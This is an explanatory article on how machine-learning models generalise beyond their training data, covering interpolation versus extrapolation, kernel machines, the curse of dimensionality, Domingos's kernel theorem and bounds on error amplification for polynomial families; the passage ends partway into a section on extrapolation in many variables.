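# Systematic generalisation: how learned structure lets models predict far from their training data

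## Interpolation, extrapolation and the argument from structure

Systematic generalisation means handling new cases correctly by applying learned structure. A child who has learned to add three-digit numbers column by column can add two six-digit numbers on the first try, because the procedure is the same in every column. Researchers in machine learning, which builds predictors by fitting them to examples, ask when a fitted model can also give right answers in regions where it has had no examples. The question has roots in statistics, numerical analysis and cognitive science, where Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised it against neural networks in 1988 as the problem of systematicity.

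### A line fitted on [0, 1]

Suppose an unknown rule turns a number x into a number y, and someone measures y at a dozen values of x between 0 and 1. Every measurement falls on the line y = 2 + 3x. Most people asked for y at x = 100 would answer 302.

The unknown rule is called the target function. The training support is the region of input space, or the set of input combinations, from which training examples can come. Here it is the interval [0, 1]. The answer 302 depends on assuming that the target function belongs to a particular function family, which is a set of functions that share a form, here all straight lines y = a + bx. This family has two degrees of freedom because two numbers, a and b, specify each line. Two exact measurements at different values of x determine both. Parabolas have three degrees of freedom, and polynomials of degree k have k + 1.

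Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. A program that can only fit straight lines has an extremely strong bias. A neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, can match almost any curve on [0, 1]. Its bias is harder to see because it comes from the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure.

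Judged by distance, a prediction at 100 looks reckless: the point lies 99 interval-widths beyond the edge of the data. Judged by the family, x = 100 is no harder than x = 0.5, since a and b fix the value at both. (With noisy measurements the distance does matter. An error of 0.01 in b moves the answer at 100 by 1.)

### Two meanings of extrapolation

The word extrapolation has two senses, and much argument comes from confusing them. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define interpolation as inference about the target inside the support of the input variable, and extrapolation as inference outside it. The other sense is geometric and uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every point in a set, like the outline a rubber band makes around pins on a board. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction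 outside it is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted this definition after a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing one.

For the line, the two senses nearly coincide, because the hull of a dozen points in [0, 1] is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. In many dimensions they differ. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost surely lies outside the convex hull of the training set. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 that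 threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

Simulations by Balestriero and colleagues suggest that real images do not escape this problem, even though they occupy only a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. For points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through d dimensions, the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with d, whereas for points in a flat four-dimensional subspace it did not grow with the surrounding space. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, which is large for images. Using a trained network's internal representation did not help either. Balestriero and colleagues tested random selections from the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, computes before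 its final decision. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the training hull; with 20, 26% did; with 30, 1%. The distance from the hull can also be substantial. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter. Since networks classify such images very well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership does not indicate performance, and they called for better definitions of interpolation and extrapolation.

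Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked for the hull in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. A stimulus halfway between two training stimuli lies between them on that line. But when the stimuli are plotted by the activity of the two neurons, they trace a curve. The hull of the two training points is the straight segment joining them, so every intermediate stimulus falls outside it.

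To recover the underlying space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder on the last hidden layer, 128 neurons wide, of each of several small image classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it. A bottleneck of 8 or even 4 numbers preserved the original classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. At 16 numbers only about half did, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the images inside with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors far better than hull membership did, and the effect of hull membership was not reliable across networks and datasets.

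These results are compatible, because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Widening the bottleneck from 8 numbers to 16 moves about half of the test images from interpolation to extrapolation, even though the classifier is unchanged. A distinction that depends on the analyst's settings is a weak basis for an account of learning. Membership in the support is more stable, because a point outside the support stays outside under any continuous and reversible change of coordinates.

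The hull also includes regions with no data, which *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls a major limitation. If an experimenter varies each of two inputs from 0 to 1 while holding the other at 0, the point (0.4, 0.4) lies inside the hull, yet no training example combines two non-zero inputs. Research on systematic generalisation investigates whether models can predict such combinations, but under the hull definition this counts as interpolation. An ordinary test photograph from the same source as the training photographs, however, counts as extrapolation.

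From here on, interpolation means prediction inside the training support and extrapolation means prediction outside it. However, the support is often unknown outside a designed experiment, as Pfister and Bühlmann point out, and the definition ignores how thinly the data cover it. For example, the support of a normal distribution is the whole number line, so strictly speaking no input is ever outside it. The experiments that matter most here avoid both problems because the experimenter sets the training range and then tests beyond it.

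### Functions that agree on the data

The basic obstacle to extrapolation is that data from one interval, however plentiful, don't determine a function's values outside it. Let h(x) be 0 for x up to 1, and c(x − 1)² for x above 1. The function 2 + 3x + h(x) passes through every measurement in the example, and would also pass through infinitely many more error-free measurements in [0, 1]. At x = 100 its value is 302 + 9801c, which can be any number because c can be any number.

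Philosophers have studied other forms of this problem. David Hume argued in 1739 that no non-circular argument justifies inference from the observed to the unobserved. Nelson Goodman later defined an object as "grue" if it is observed before some fixed date and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for all the others. The problem also arises in neural networks. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) cites Dong and Ma, who showed that some pairs of two-layer networks match perfectly on one distribution of inputs but behave very differently on a wider one.

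How bad the problem is depends on the family. Shen and Meinshausen measure it as follows. For a family F with training support S, take every pair of members f and f′ that agree everywhere on S, and find the largest gap between them at any point within distance δ of S:

U(δ) = sup |f(x′) − f′(x′)|, over all x′ within δ of S and all f, f′ in F with f = f′ on S.

They call this the extrapolation uncertainty. It is 0 for straight lines and 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in size, so with L = 5, two such functions that agree on [0, 1] can differ by 990 at x = 100. The uncertainty is infinite for functions known only to never decrease, because nothing limits how steeply they climb past x = 1. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to text, using the distance from a prompt to the nearest prompt in the training support as δ.

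Extrapolating from data therefore requires an assumption, and Pfister and Bühlmann sort these assumptions into rough groups. Some fix a formula for the whole input space, such as a line. Others impose a property, such as periodicity or additivity, that carries over from the support of the data to the rest of the input space. Others appeal to a mechanism, such as a physical law or a causal model. Flexible learners make very few assumptions of any of these kinds. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' trouble beyond the data range to their assuming almost nothing about the process that generates the data.

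The assumption that allows extrapolation can concern where the noise enters the model rather than the shape of the curve. In the usual regression model, y = g(x) + noise, the noise is added to the output, and measurements at the edge of the support give no information about g beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen consider y = g(x + noise) instead, so a measurement at x = 1 with noise of 0.3 gives the value g(1.3). They prove that if g is smooth and always rises or always falls, and the noise is unbounded in both directions, the full distribution of responses inside the support determines the distribution everywhere outside it. Under the same conditions on g and the noise, the usual model has infinite extrapolation uncertainty. The result depends on the noise really being added before g is applied.

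A family need not have few degrees of freedom to support extrapolation. *ANGLE* (2026) restricts its models to real analytic functions, those that a convergent power series describes around every point. (The function h above is not analytic, because it has a join at x = 1.) Two such functions that agree on the training support must agree across the whole connected domain (the identity theorem), even though no finite list of numbers is enough to specify a member of the family. The theorem requires exact knowledge of the function on the support, but real data are finite and noisy. Without a further constraint, such as a bound on the function's size, a tiny error on the support can correspond to a huge error outside it.

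Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, give conditions under which that instability goes away. They consider functions of very many variables that are holomorphic, the complex-number counterpart of analytic, and that become smoother from one variable to the next. Training inputs fill the range from −1 to 1 in each variable. Test inputs may come from anywhere in a wider box, even entirely outside the training range. If the function's smoothness increases fast enough relative to how much the box widens, the worst error in the box shrinks as a power of the number of training examples, up to a noise term. For some targets, the box may widen without limit in the later variables. This is a strong positive result, but it holds for an explicitly described class of functions, and how far the box may extend depends on the target's smoothness.

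### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting correct predictions far from the data is an argument from structure. It has four premises.

1. On the training support, the target function coincides with a member of some small function family. When this fails, as when the target is a gentle curve that looks straight on [0, 1], the best line fits the measurements and drifts away from the target outside them.
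2. The data leave only one member of that family standing, a condition called identifiability. When this fails, several members fit equally well and part company elsewhere, as lines of every slope do if all the measurements were at x = 0.5.
3. Among all the functions that fit the data, the learner prefers the one in that family. When this fails, a flexible network reproduces every training example and returns something other than 302 at x = 100.
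4. The same member of the family still describes the target in the new region. When this fails, the learner applies the right rule where it no longer holds, as with a spring that stretches in proportion to its load until it starts to deform.

Together, the premises imply that the learner's predictions in the new region are right. The learner's function is in the family by the third premise, and by the first two it is the same member that describes the target on the support. By the fourth, that member also describes the target in the new region. The family is "small" if the available data are enough for the second premise to hold. Two points are enough for lines, but other families may need a great many.

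The premises have to be checked in different ways. Identifiability can often be settled by proof. Held-out data from the training support can provide evidence against the first premise. No training data can test the fourth, as h(x) illustrates, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical theory or a test in the new region. In many experiments on neural networks, the experimenter constructs the target so that the other premises are known to hold, and the result tests only the third premise, which concerns the learner's preference.

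In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) used a task proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a model learns to copy five-digit binary numbers. They trained a linear network, with a separate weight for each pairing of input and output digit, on the even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested it on the odd numbers. It copied the even numbers almost perfectly but failed on the odd ones, with a mean squared error of 0.99. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the weights on that digit were multiplied by zero in every training example. The training data therefore could not determine those weights, and identifiability failed even though every function involved was linear.

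A convolutional network, which applies the same five weights at each position, reduced the error on odd numbers to 0.00003. It can represent fewer functions, because it must apply the same rule to the last digit as to the first. The network can therefore learn the rule for the last digit, which is constant in training, from the digits that vary. Swapping the 0s and 1s also worked, because the last input was then never zero in training. Mitchell and colleagues dismiss this as a hack that would fail if more than one digit were constant. They add that the standard remedies for poor generalisation, such as penalties on large weights, do not help with this task.

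The same paper gives Edmond Halley's work as an example of successful extrapolation. In 1705 Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbital period was twice as long as any known to Newton. Earlier models needed a separate set of circles for each body, so data on the planets could not be used to predict a comet's path. Newton's law applied to both, and a few observations of the comet were enough to determine its orbit.

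Mitchell and colleagues also report an objection from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who holds that no method extrapolates. On his view, a method that seems to extrapolate has found a representation in which familiar and unfamiliar cases look alike, and it interpolates there. One of the successful networks in the copying experiment lends this view some support. It first converted the binary digits into a single ordinary number, so that an odd number fell between two even ones. But someone had to choose that conversion, and it helps only because copying works the same way for odd and even numbers. Similarly, choosing a representation in which a comet and a planet look the same already assumes that one law governs them, which is what the first and fourth premises assert.

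## Predictors that rely on nearby examples

A local predictor is a learner that predicts the output at a point mostly from the training examples near it. Local predictors don't satisfy the third premise, by design. Given a dozen measurements from the line y = 2 + 3x on [0, 1], they fit the data well, but their predictions at x = 100 are far from the correct value of 302.

### From neighbours to kernels

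The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts at x by finding the k training inputs closest to x and averaging their outputs. Suppose the twelve inputs run in even steps from 0 to 1, and k = 3. At x = 100 the three nearest inputs are 9/11, 10/11 and 1, so the method predicts the average of their outputs, 4.73. It makes the same prediction at x = 2 and at x = 1,000,000, because the same three inputs are nearest there too.

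A kernel machine replaces the cut-off at k with a graded score. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are and so how much one informs the prediction at the other. The prediction is

f(x) = c + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the learning algorithm chooses the weights α and the constant c. The usual local choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/σ²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ.

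With σ = 1 and c = 0, the machine exactly fits two measurements from the line, 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, when its weights are 0.19 and 4.93. At x = 0.5 it gives 3.99, near the true value of 3.5. At x = 2 it gives 1.82 where the line gives 8, and at x = 3 it gives 0.09 where the line gives 11. At x = 100 its output is 0 to more than 4,000 decimal places.

Far from the training data, every kernel term in f(x) approaches zero, leaving only the constant c. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) extends this argument to any kernel that levels off with distance, showing that the prediction still converges to a constant. A classifier uses only the sign of f(x), so if that constant is exactly 0, the tiny remaining terms determine the class. With a Gaussian kernel, the nearest training example usually dominates these terms, and the classifier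 then predicts that example's label, however far away it is.

### The cost of extra dimensions

Inside the training support, local predictors do converge on the target as data accumulate. The trouble is how much data they need. A narrow kernel averages over few examples, so noise gets through. A wide kernel blurs the target. For a broad class of kernel estimators with n examples in d dimensions, Bengio and colleagues quote the standard formula

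expected error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n. The first term is the noise, since a neighbourhood of width σ holds roughly nσ^d examples, and the second is the blurring. The best width is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)).

If 100 examples give a certain error in one dimension, reaching the same error in d dimensions takes on the order of 100^((4+d)/5) examples, which is roughly 400,000 in ten dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension, 11 times as many in ten, and 67 million times as many in a hundred. This is the curse of dimensionality, a name the mathematician Richard Bellman coined in work on control problems.

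The geometry behind it is simple. Spread the data evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and cut out a smaller cube that holds 1% of them. Its sides have length 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.63 in ten dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred. So the "neighbours" of a point come from almost the full range of every variable. (Kernels that add up separate comparisons of a few variables each can avoid this, as the section on functions that split into parts explains.)

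If the data lie on a manifold, a curve or curved surface within the larger space, the performance of local methods depends on the manifold's dimension rather than that of the larger space. Photographs of one object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but they trace a one-dimensional curve because only the angle changes. Local methods can do well on such data.

Even a low-dimensional manifold can bend sharply. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, give the example of a letter W sliding across an image. A single pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times during one slide. A U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a copy of itself a few pixels to the side, so the nearest stored image can easily be the wrong letter. They conclude that the amount of variation in the target matters more than the number of dimensions.

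### Parity and the number of Gaussians

That claim has an exact version for Gaussian kernels. A theorem by Schmitt (2002) implies that a sum of k Gaussians of equal width on a line, plus a constant, crosses zero at most 2k times. The classifier changes its answer where such a sum crosses zero, so if a straight line through the input space crosses the boundary between two classes m times, the classifier needs at least m/2 Gaussians, each centred on a training example. Bengio and colleagues draw a sine-curve boundary that a line crosses 19 times, which takes at least 10 Gaussians, even though a few numbers specify the curve completely. They add that a cruder boundary might work well enough if most of the data lay far from the true one.

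Their main result is about parity, which is whether a string of d binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The target is +1 for even and −1 for odd. They prove that a Gaussian kernel machine with its Gaussians centred on such strings needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to classify every string correctly. For d = 20, that is 524,288, half of all possible inputs.

The proof first leaves out the constant c. Induction on d then shows that every correct sum must give each even string a positive weight and each odd string a negative one, so every string needs its own Gaussian. With the constant, at least half of the strings still need one. Every string has the same number of others at each distance, so a sum of equally weighted Gaussians over all the strings has the same value at every string and can replace c. This replacement adds the same amount to every weight. If fewer than half of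 the strings had a Gaussian, at least one even string and one odd string would start with weight zero and end with equal weights. This is a contradiction, because a correct sum without a constant must give them weights of opposite sign.

The bound is tight. A machine with a negative constant and a positive weight on each even string solves the problem with exactly 2^(d−1) Gaussians, in effect by storing a list of those strings.

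The theorem covers only machines that are right on every string, so it does not rule out a smaller one that is right on most of them. But in all of Bengio and colleagues' parity experiments, the error on new strings was 50% or more. In one, they trained a support vector machine, a widely used kernel classifier, on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 digits. It misclassified 90% of 20,000 new strings, far worse than guessing. Nearly 90% of the new strings differed from their nearest training string in a single digit. Changing one digit always flips the parity, so copying the neighbour's label was almost always wrong.

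The result also depends on where the Gaussians can be placed. If they can be centred anywhere, d + 1 are enough, or 21 for d = 20. Bengio and colleagues place them along the diagonal from the all-zeros corner of the cube to the all-ones corner, with alternating signs. The point on the diagonal closest to a string depends only on how many 1s the string contains, so each Gaussian handles one possible count. This takes far fewer Gaussians, but choosing those centres already assumes that only the count matters. That assumption determines the family of functions, and the Gaussians only set the value for each count.

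### Functions that vary a lot and are easy to describe

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux argue in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that functions with many ups and downs can be learned without detailed knowledge of the task. The sine function and parity both vary as often as one likes, yet each can be written in about one line of C code. A learner that preferred functions with short programs would need few examples of either. The length of the shortest program for a function, called its Kolmogorov complexity, can stay small while the number of variations grows without limit.

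Local predictors rely on smoothness, the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Smoothness is a reasonable inductive bias for many tasks, but it does not help a model use examples from one region to predict in a distant region that follows the same rule. Bengio and colleagues argue that a bias can cover many tasks without being local. They use a search through C programs to illustrate this point, but do not recommend it as a method.

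In a small experiment in *Non-Local Manifold Parzen Windows*, Bengio, Larochelle and Vincent trained a neural network on handwritten digits from nine classes, leaving out the digit 1. Each training digit was shown upright and rotated by 0.1 and 0.2 radians. For any image, the network estimated the direction in which rotation would move it in pixel space. On rotated 1s, the network-based method had a negative log-likelihood of −76.03, where lower is better, against 58.33 and 65.94 for two local methods. All three methods had the upright 1s to start from, so the test isolated whether rotation carried over to a new digit. The setup somewhat favoured that outcome, because the experimenters allowed only one direction of change per image so that the network would pick up rotation.

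Bengio and LeCun proposed deep networks, which stack many layers of adjustable units, as the general way to overcome the limits of predictors that rely on nearby examples. Part of their argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "local". A detector that looks at one 5-by-5 patch of an image is local in the image but not in the space of all possible images, because it responds in the same way whatever the other pixels show. To find two motifs that can each appear in 1,000 places, a machine that matches whole images needs a million templates, one for every pair of places, while a machine that uses patch detectors needs only 2,000, one for each motif in each place.

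### The claim that deep networks are local too

In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argued instead that deep networks perform only "local generalization", meaning that their outputs quickly stop making sense once inputs differ even slightly from the training data. To land a rocket on the moon, he wrote, a deep network would need thousands or even millions of launch trials to densely cover the possible launch settings, whereas people derive the settings from physics and succeed within a few attempts. He called the human ability "extreme generalization".

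His later textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a more careful account. Natural data such as images of digits lie on a low-dimensional manifold in the space of possible pixel values, and training gradually fits a smooth approximation to it. The network then interpolates along this learned manifold. A path along the manifold turns one digit into another through digit-like images, whereas averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't produce a digit. He still classes this as local generalisation and says that training data must cover the manifold densely.

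A later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* extends the claim to large language models, describing them as interpolative databases of memorised programs. Some of its evidence is out of date now that scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles have risen so much, including a simple puzzle that it says no leading model can solve.

Some measurements fit Chollet's account. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example predicted an image classifier's errors, and concluded that typical networks seem to work by interpolation. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so they cannot show what a network does when the target follows a simple rule that also holds beyond the training data.

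The theoretical part of Chollet's argument is weaker. He reasons that networks need dense data because they must be smooth and continuous for training to work. But the line 2 + 3x is smooth, and two measurements are enough to determine it if we already know the function is a straight line. Whether a network's design and training narrow the possible functions in a similar way is an empirical question.

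Anyone who says that a model interpolates on a learned manifold grants learned structure a large role, because training helps determine which inputs count as close. If training places all strings with an even number of 1s together and all those with an odd number together, parity becomes an interpolation problem. This is close to Dietterich's view, and training still has to find that representation.

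### Domingos's theorem

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives the most general argument that networks depend on stored examples. It proves that the standard way of training networks produces something close to the kernel formula above. If this implied that networks were local predictors, the curse of dimensionality and the collapse to a default would apply to them too.

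Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training examples. The gradient at an input x is a list that records, for each weight, how much the output at x would change if that weight increased slightly. A step that corrects the output at a training input xₙ moves the weights along the gradient at xₙ. The effect on the output at x depends on how well the two gradients line up, which their dot product measures (multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results). Call this product K_s(x, xₙ), where s is the time in training. For squared error and N training examples, adding up all the steps gives

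f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ (f_s(xₙ) − yₙ) K_s(x, xₙ) ds,

where f₀ is the network before training and f_s the network at time s. Each training example thus contributes its error at each moment, weighted by its similarity to x at that moment.

The formula is exact for infinitely small steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended it to steps of ordinary size, with an approximation error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) adds that changing the step size during training only inserts an extra factor into the integral. The formula is still not quite a standard kernel machine, because when it is rearranged into that form, the weight on each example and the term that replaces the constant both vary with x.

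Whether the formula implies locality depends on the kernel, and the line provides a direct test. For the model a + bx, the gradient at x is the pair (1, x), so K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. Start from a = b = 0 and train on the same two measurements as before, 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. The weights on the two examples come out as −1 and 3, and

f(x) = −1 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (1 + x) = 2 + 3x.

With this kernel, the prediction at x = 100 is 302, and the influence of the measurement at x = 1 grows with distance, from a score of 1.5 at x = 0.5 to 101 at x = 100. The Gaussian machine used the same two examples in the same kind of sum and predicted 0 at x = 100.

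A model can be a kernel machine without being a local predictor. In a deep network, the kernel also changes as the weights change, so training helps determine which examples count as similar. Domingos himself notes that the peaks of a sine wave can all be close together in terms of gradients, however far apart they are as inputs. Yet he also uses the theorem to explain why networks are brittle away from their training data. That explanation assumes that the learned kernel fades with distance in the input space, which the theorem does not establish.

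To see what learned kernels look like in practice, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on a circle from points in a disc inside it. They then listed the 100 training points most similar to a given point under the network's kernel. The list largely matched the 100 nearest points by ordinary distance, so this kernel was close to local. In another task, where a straight line separated the classes, the kernel had stretched the space so that most of a point's closest neighbours shared its label.

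Their harder task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple procedure solves it by scanning each row of pixels from left to right and tracking whether the number of outline pixels so far is odd or even, which is parity again. A U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training. On a more intricate shape, the area shared by its answer and the correct one was only 51% of their combined area.

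They then reduced the problem to single rows of 128 pixels and built a network whose layers matched the parity calculation, combining neighbouring values in pairs and halving the row at each stage. The training set had 10,000 rows, each with exactly 10 marked pixels, out of more than 10¹⁴ possible such rows. On 100,000 rows with 20 marked pixels, the trained network's error was 10⁻⁷. All of these rows lie outside the training support, and each differs from every training row in at least 10 places. Domingos's formula applies equally to this network and the U-Net, so the formula alone is not enough to predict which of them will extrapolate.

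However, the success was fragile. When the layers were too narrow, the network found the solution only if its starting weights were close to a correct set that the experimenters had worked out by hand. Slightly enlarging one of its filters stopped it from converging. With extra layers, it converged to an approximate solution whose error rose from about 10⁻⁴ on rows with 4 marked pixels to 10⁻² on rows with 20.

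## How fast errors grow outside the data

The last of those networks learned nearly the right rule, but its error still grew a hundredfold on rows with more marked pixels. Real data are finite and noisy, so a learner restricted to the right family of functions usually learns a close approximation of the target. How far that approximation departs from the target outside the region covered by the training data depends on the family.

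### Polynomials

Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree n, and a learner fits another polynomial of degree n that stays within e of it on [−1, 1]. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most n, and at a point x beyond 1 it can be as large as e × T_n(x), where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. For degrees 1, 2 and 3, these polynomials are x, 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x. Each later one is 2x times the previous one, minus the one before that.

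No polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] can exceed the Chebyshev polynomial T_n at any point beyond 1. On that interval, T_n also stays between −1 and 1, and it reaches those two limits alternately at n + 1 points. Suppose some polynomial p of degree n stayed within the same limits but exceeded T_n at a point beyond 1. Scaling p down gives a polynomial q that equals T_n at that point and lies strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval. Then T_n − q changes sign between each pair of neighbouring points where T_n reaches its limits, so it has n zeros in the interval. It has another zero where q equals T_n beyond 1, which makes n + 1. This is impossible, because a polynomial of degree at most n that isn't zero everywhere has at most n zeros.

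Outside the interval, T_n(x) = (ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = x + √(x² − 1). The worst-case error therefore grows exponentially with the degree:

| Degree | Degrees of freedom | Factor at x = 1.1 | Factor at x = 2 | Factor at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.6 | 362 | 3,363 |
| 10 | 11 | 42 | 262,087 | 22,619,537 |

A line that is accurate to 0.001 on [−1, 1] is off by at most 0.002 at x = 2, while a polynomial of degree 10 with the same accuracy can be off by 262. If the data lie on [0, 1], rescaling that interval to [−1, 1] moves x = 100 to x = 199. An error of 0.01 within the interval can then grow to 1.99 for a line, which is tolerable when the answer is 302, but to 792 for a parabola and about 5 × 10²³ for a polynomial of degree 10.

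### One parameter can be too many

A low parameter count does not guarantee small errors, however. Take the target sin(2πx), which completes one cycle per unit of x, and a fitted sine wave whose frequency is 1% too high. On [0, 1] the two never differ by more than about 0.063. After 50 periods the fitted wave is half a cycle ahead, so at x = 50.25 the target is 1 and the prediction is almost exactly −1. A line whose slope is 1% too steep would still be roughly right at that distance. (Networks with periodic features, which the next section discusses, inherit this sensitivity.)

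The sine family is also far too flexible. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the VC dimension, which measures the capacity of a family of two-class classifiers. It is the largest number m such that the family can produce all 2^m labellings of some set of m points. Thresholded lines, sign(a + bx), have two parameters and a VC dimension of 2. The family sign(sin(wx)) has only one parameter, w, but its VC dimension is infinite.

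The construction places the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To fit any list of labels, w is set to π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first label is negative, 100 if the second is, 1,000 if the third is, and so on, so the sum's digits record the labels. For the labels −, +, − this gives w = 1,011π. The values of wx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as required.

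The placement of the points matters, because no value of w gives the labels +, +, −, + to the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The unlimited range of w matters too. If w must lie between 0 and 100 and the points between 0 and 1, each point changes its label at most 31 times as w rises. Eight points can then receive at most 8 × 31 + 1 = 249 labellings, fewer than the 256 needed for a VC dimension of 8. Limiting the frequency therefore makes the capacity finite without changing the number of parameters.

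For the argument from structure to work, "low-dimensional" must mean that the model has few degrees of freedom and that the data determine them stably, so that a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the prediction at the new point. Identifiability from perfect data is a weaker condition, which both the sine wave and the polynomial of degree 10 satisfy.

### Measuring and limiting the amplification

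For any family made by adding up fixed functions with adjustable coefficients, we can compute the largest factor by which the squared error can grow from the training region to a new region before seeing any outputs. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) does this by rewriting the family in terms of functions that are orthonormal on the training region, so that the squared error there is the sum of the squared coefficient errors. The integrals of the products of these functions over the new region form a matrix G. The largest eigenvalue of G is the largest growth factor, and some error in the family attains it.

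For lines fitted on [0, 1] and used on [1, 2], the orthonormal functions are 1 and √3(2x − 1), and G has the rows (1, 3.46) and (3.46, 13). Its largest eigenvalue is 13.9, so the root-mean-square error can grow by a factor of at most 3.7. Hay and Sharon used the first 20 Legendre polynomials (degrees 0 to 19), training on [−1, 0.9) and predicting on [0.9, 1]. The largest eigenvalue was 372,167, so the root-mean-square error can grow up to about 610-fold, even though the prediction interval is only a nineteenth as wide as the training interval.

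The worst case occurs only when the error points in one particular direction in the space of coefficients. Hay and Sharon also consider errors that are equally likely to point in any direction. In a test with nine functions on a sphere, the median amplification of the squared error was 17 times smaller than the maximum. However, they chose the uniform distribution as a convenient baseline, and the errors of a real fitting procedure may point more often in directions with high amplification.

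Their remedy for large amplification is the anchor function, a rough guess guaranteed to lie within a distance δ of the target in the new region. The guarantee may come from physical knowledge or from the eigenvalue bound. The functions within δ of the anchor form a ball that contains the target. If a fitted prediction lies outside this ball, they replace it with the nearest function in the ball, which is closer to every function in the ball, including the target. If this correction moves the prediction by Δ, the error falls by at least Δ√(Δ/(δ + Δ)) and at most Δ.

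The proof assumes that the target belongs to a known family with finitely many coefficients and that δ is an upper limit. If δ is too small, the ball may exclude the target, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In one experiment, Hay and Sharon fitted a polynomial of degree 12 to noisy measurements of a damped oscillation on [−1, 0] and used it to predict the oscillation on (0, 1]. Their correction used the constant 0 as its anchor and the known bound of ±1.2 on the oscillation. It reduced the root error from 1.737 to 1.153, but the anchor alone would have given a root error below 0.6 because the oscillation decays so quickly. The theorem guarantees only that the corrected prediction is no worse than the original.

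They also used the method to predict the Earth's magnetic field near the pole from the rest of a meridian, using the World Magnetic Model. Correcting a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, cut its root error from 6,174 to 1,282. Here they derived δ from the eigenvalue bound for polynomials of degree 8. The curve they used as the true field is a piecewise cubic, not a polynomial of that degree, so strictly the theorem does not apply and the improvement is empirical.

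In a sphere experiment, the correction reduced the average error from 19.09 to 7.13 with 50 training points and made no difference with 5,000. An anchor helps most when the data determine the coefficients poorly, because it supplies information about the new region that the training data lack.

### Stable extrapolation in many variables

Most targets are not exactly polynomials, so a learner must also choose the degree. A higher-degree polynomial approximates the target better but amplifies noise more. The one-variable analysis that Adcock and colleagues build on shows how severe this trade-off can be.

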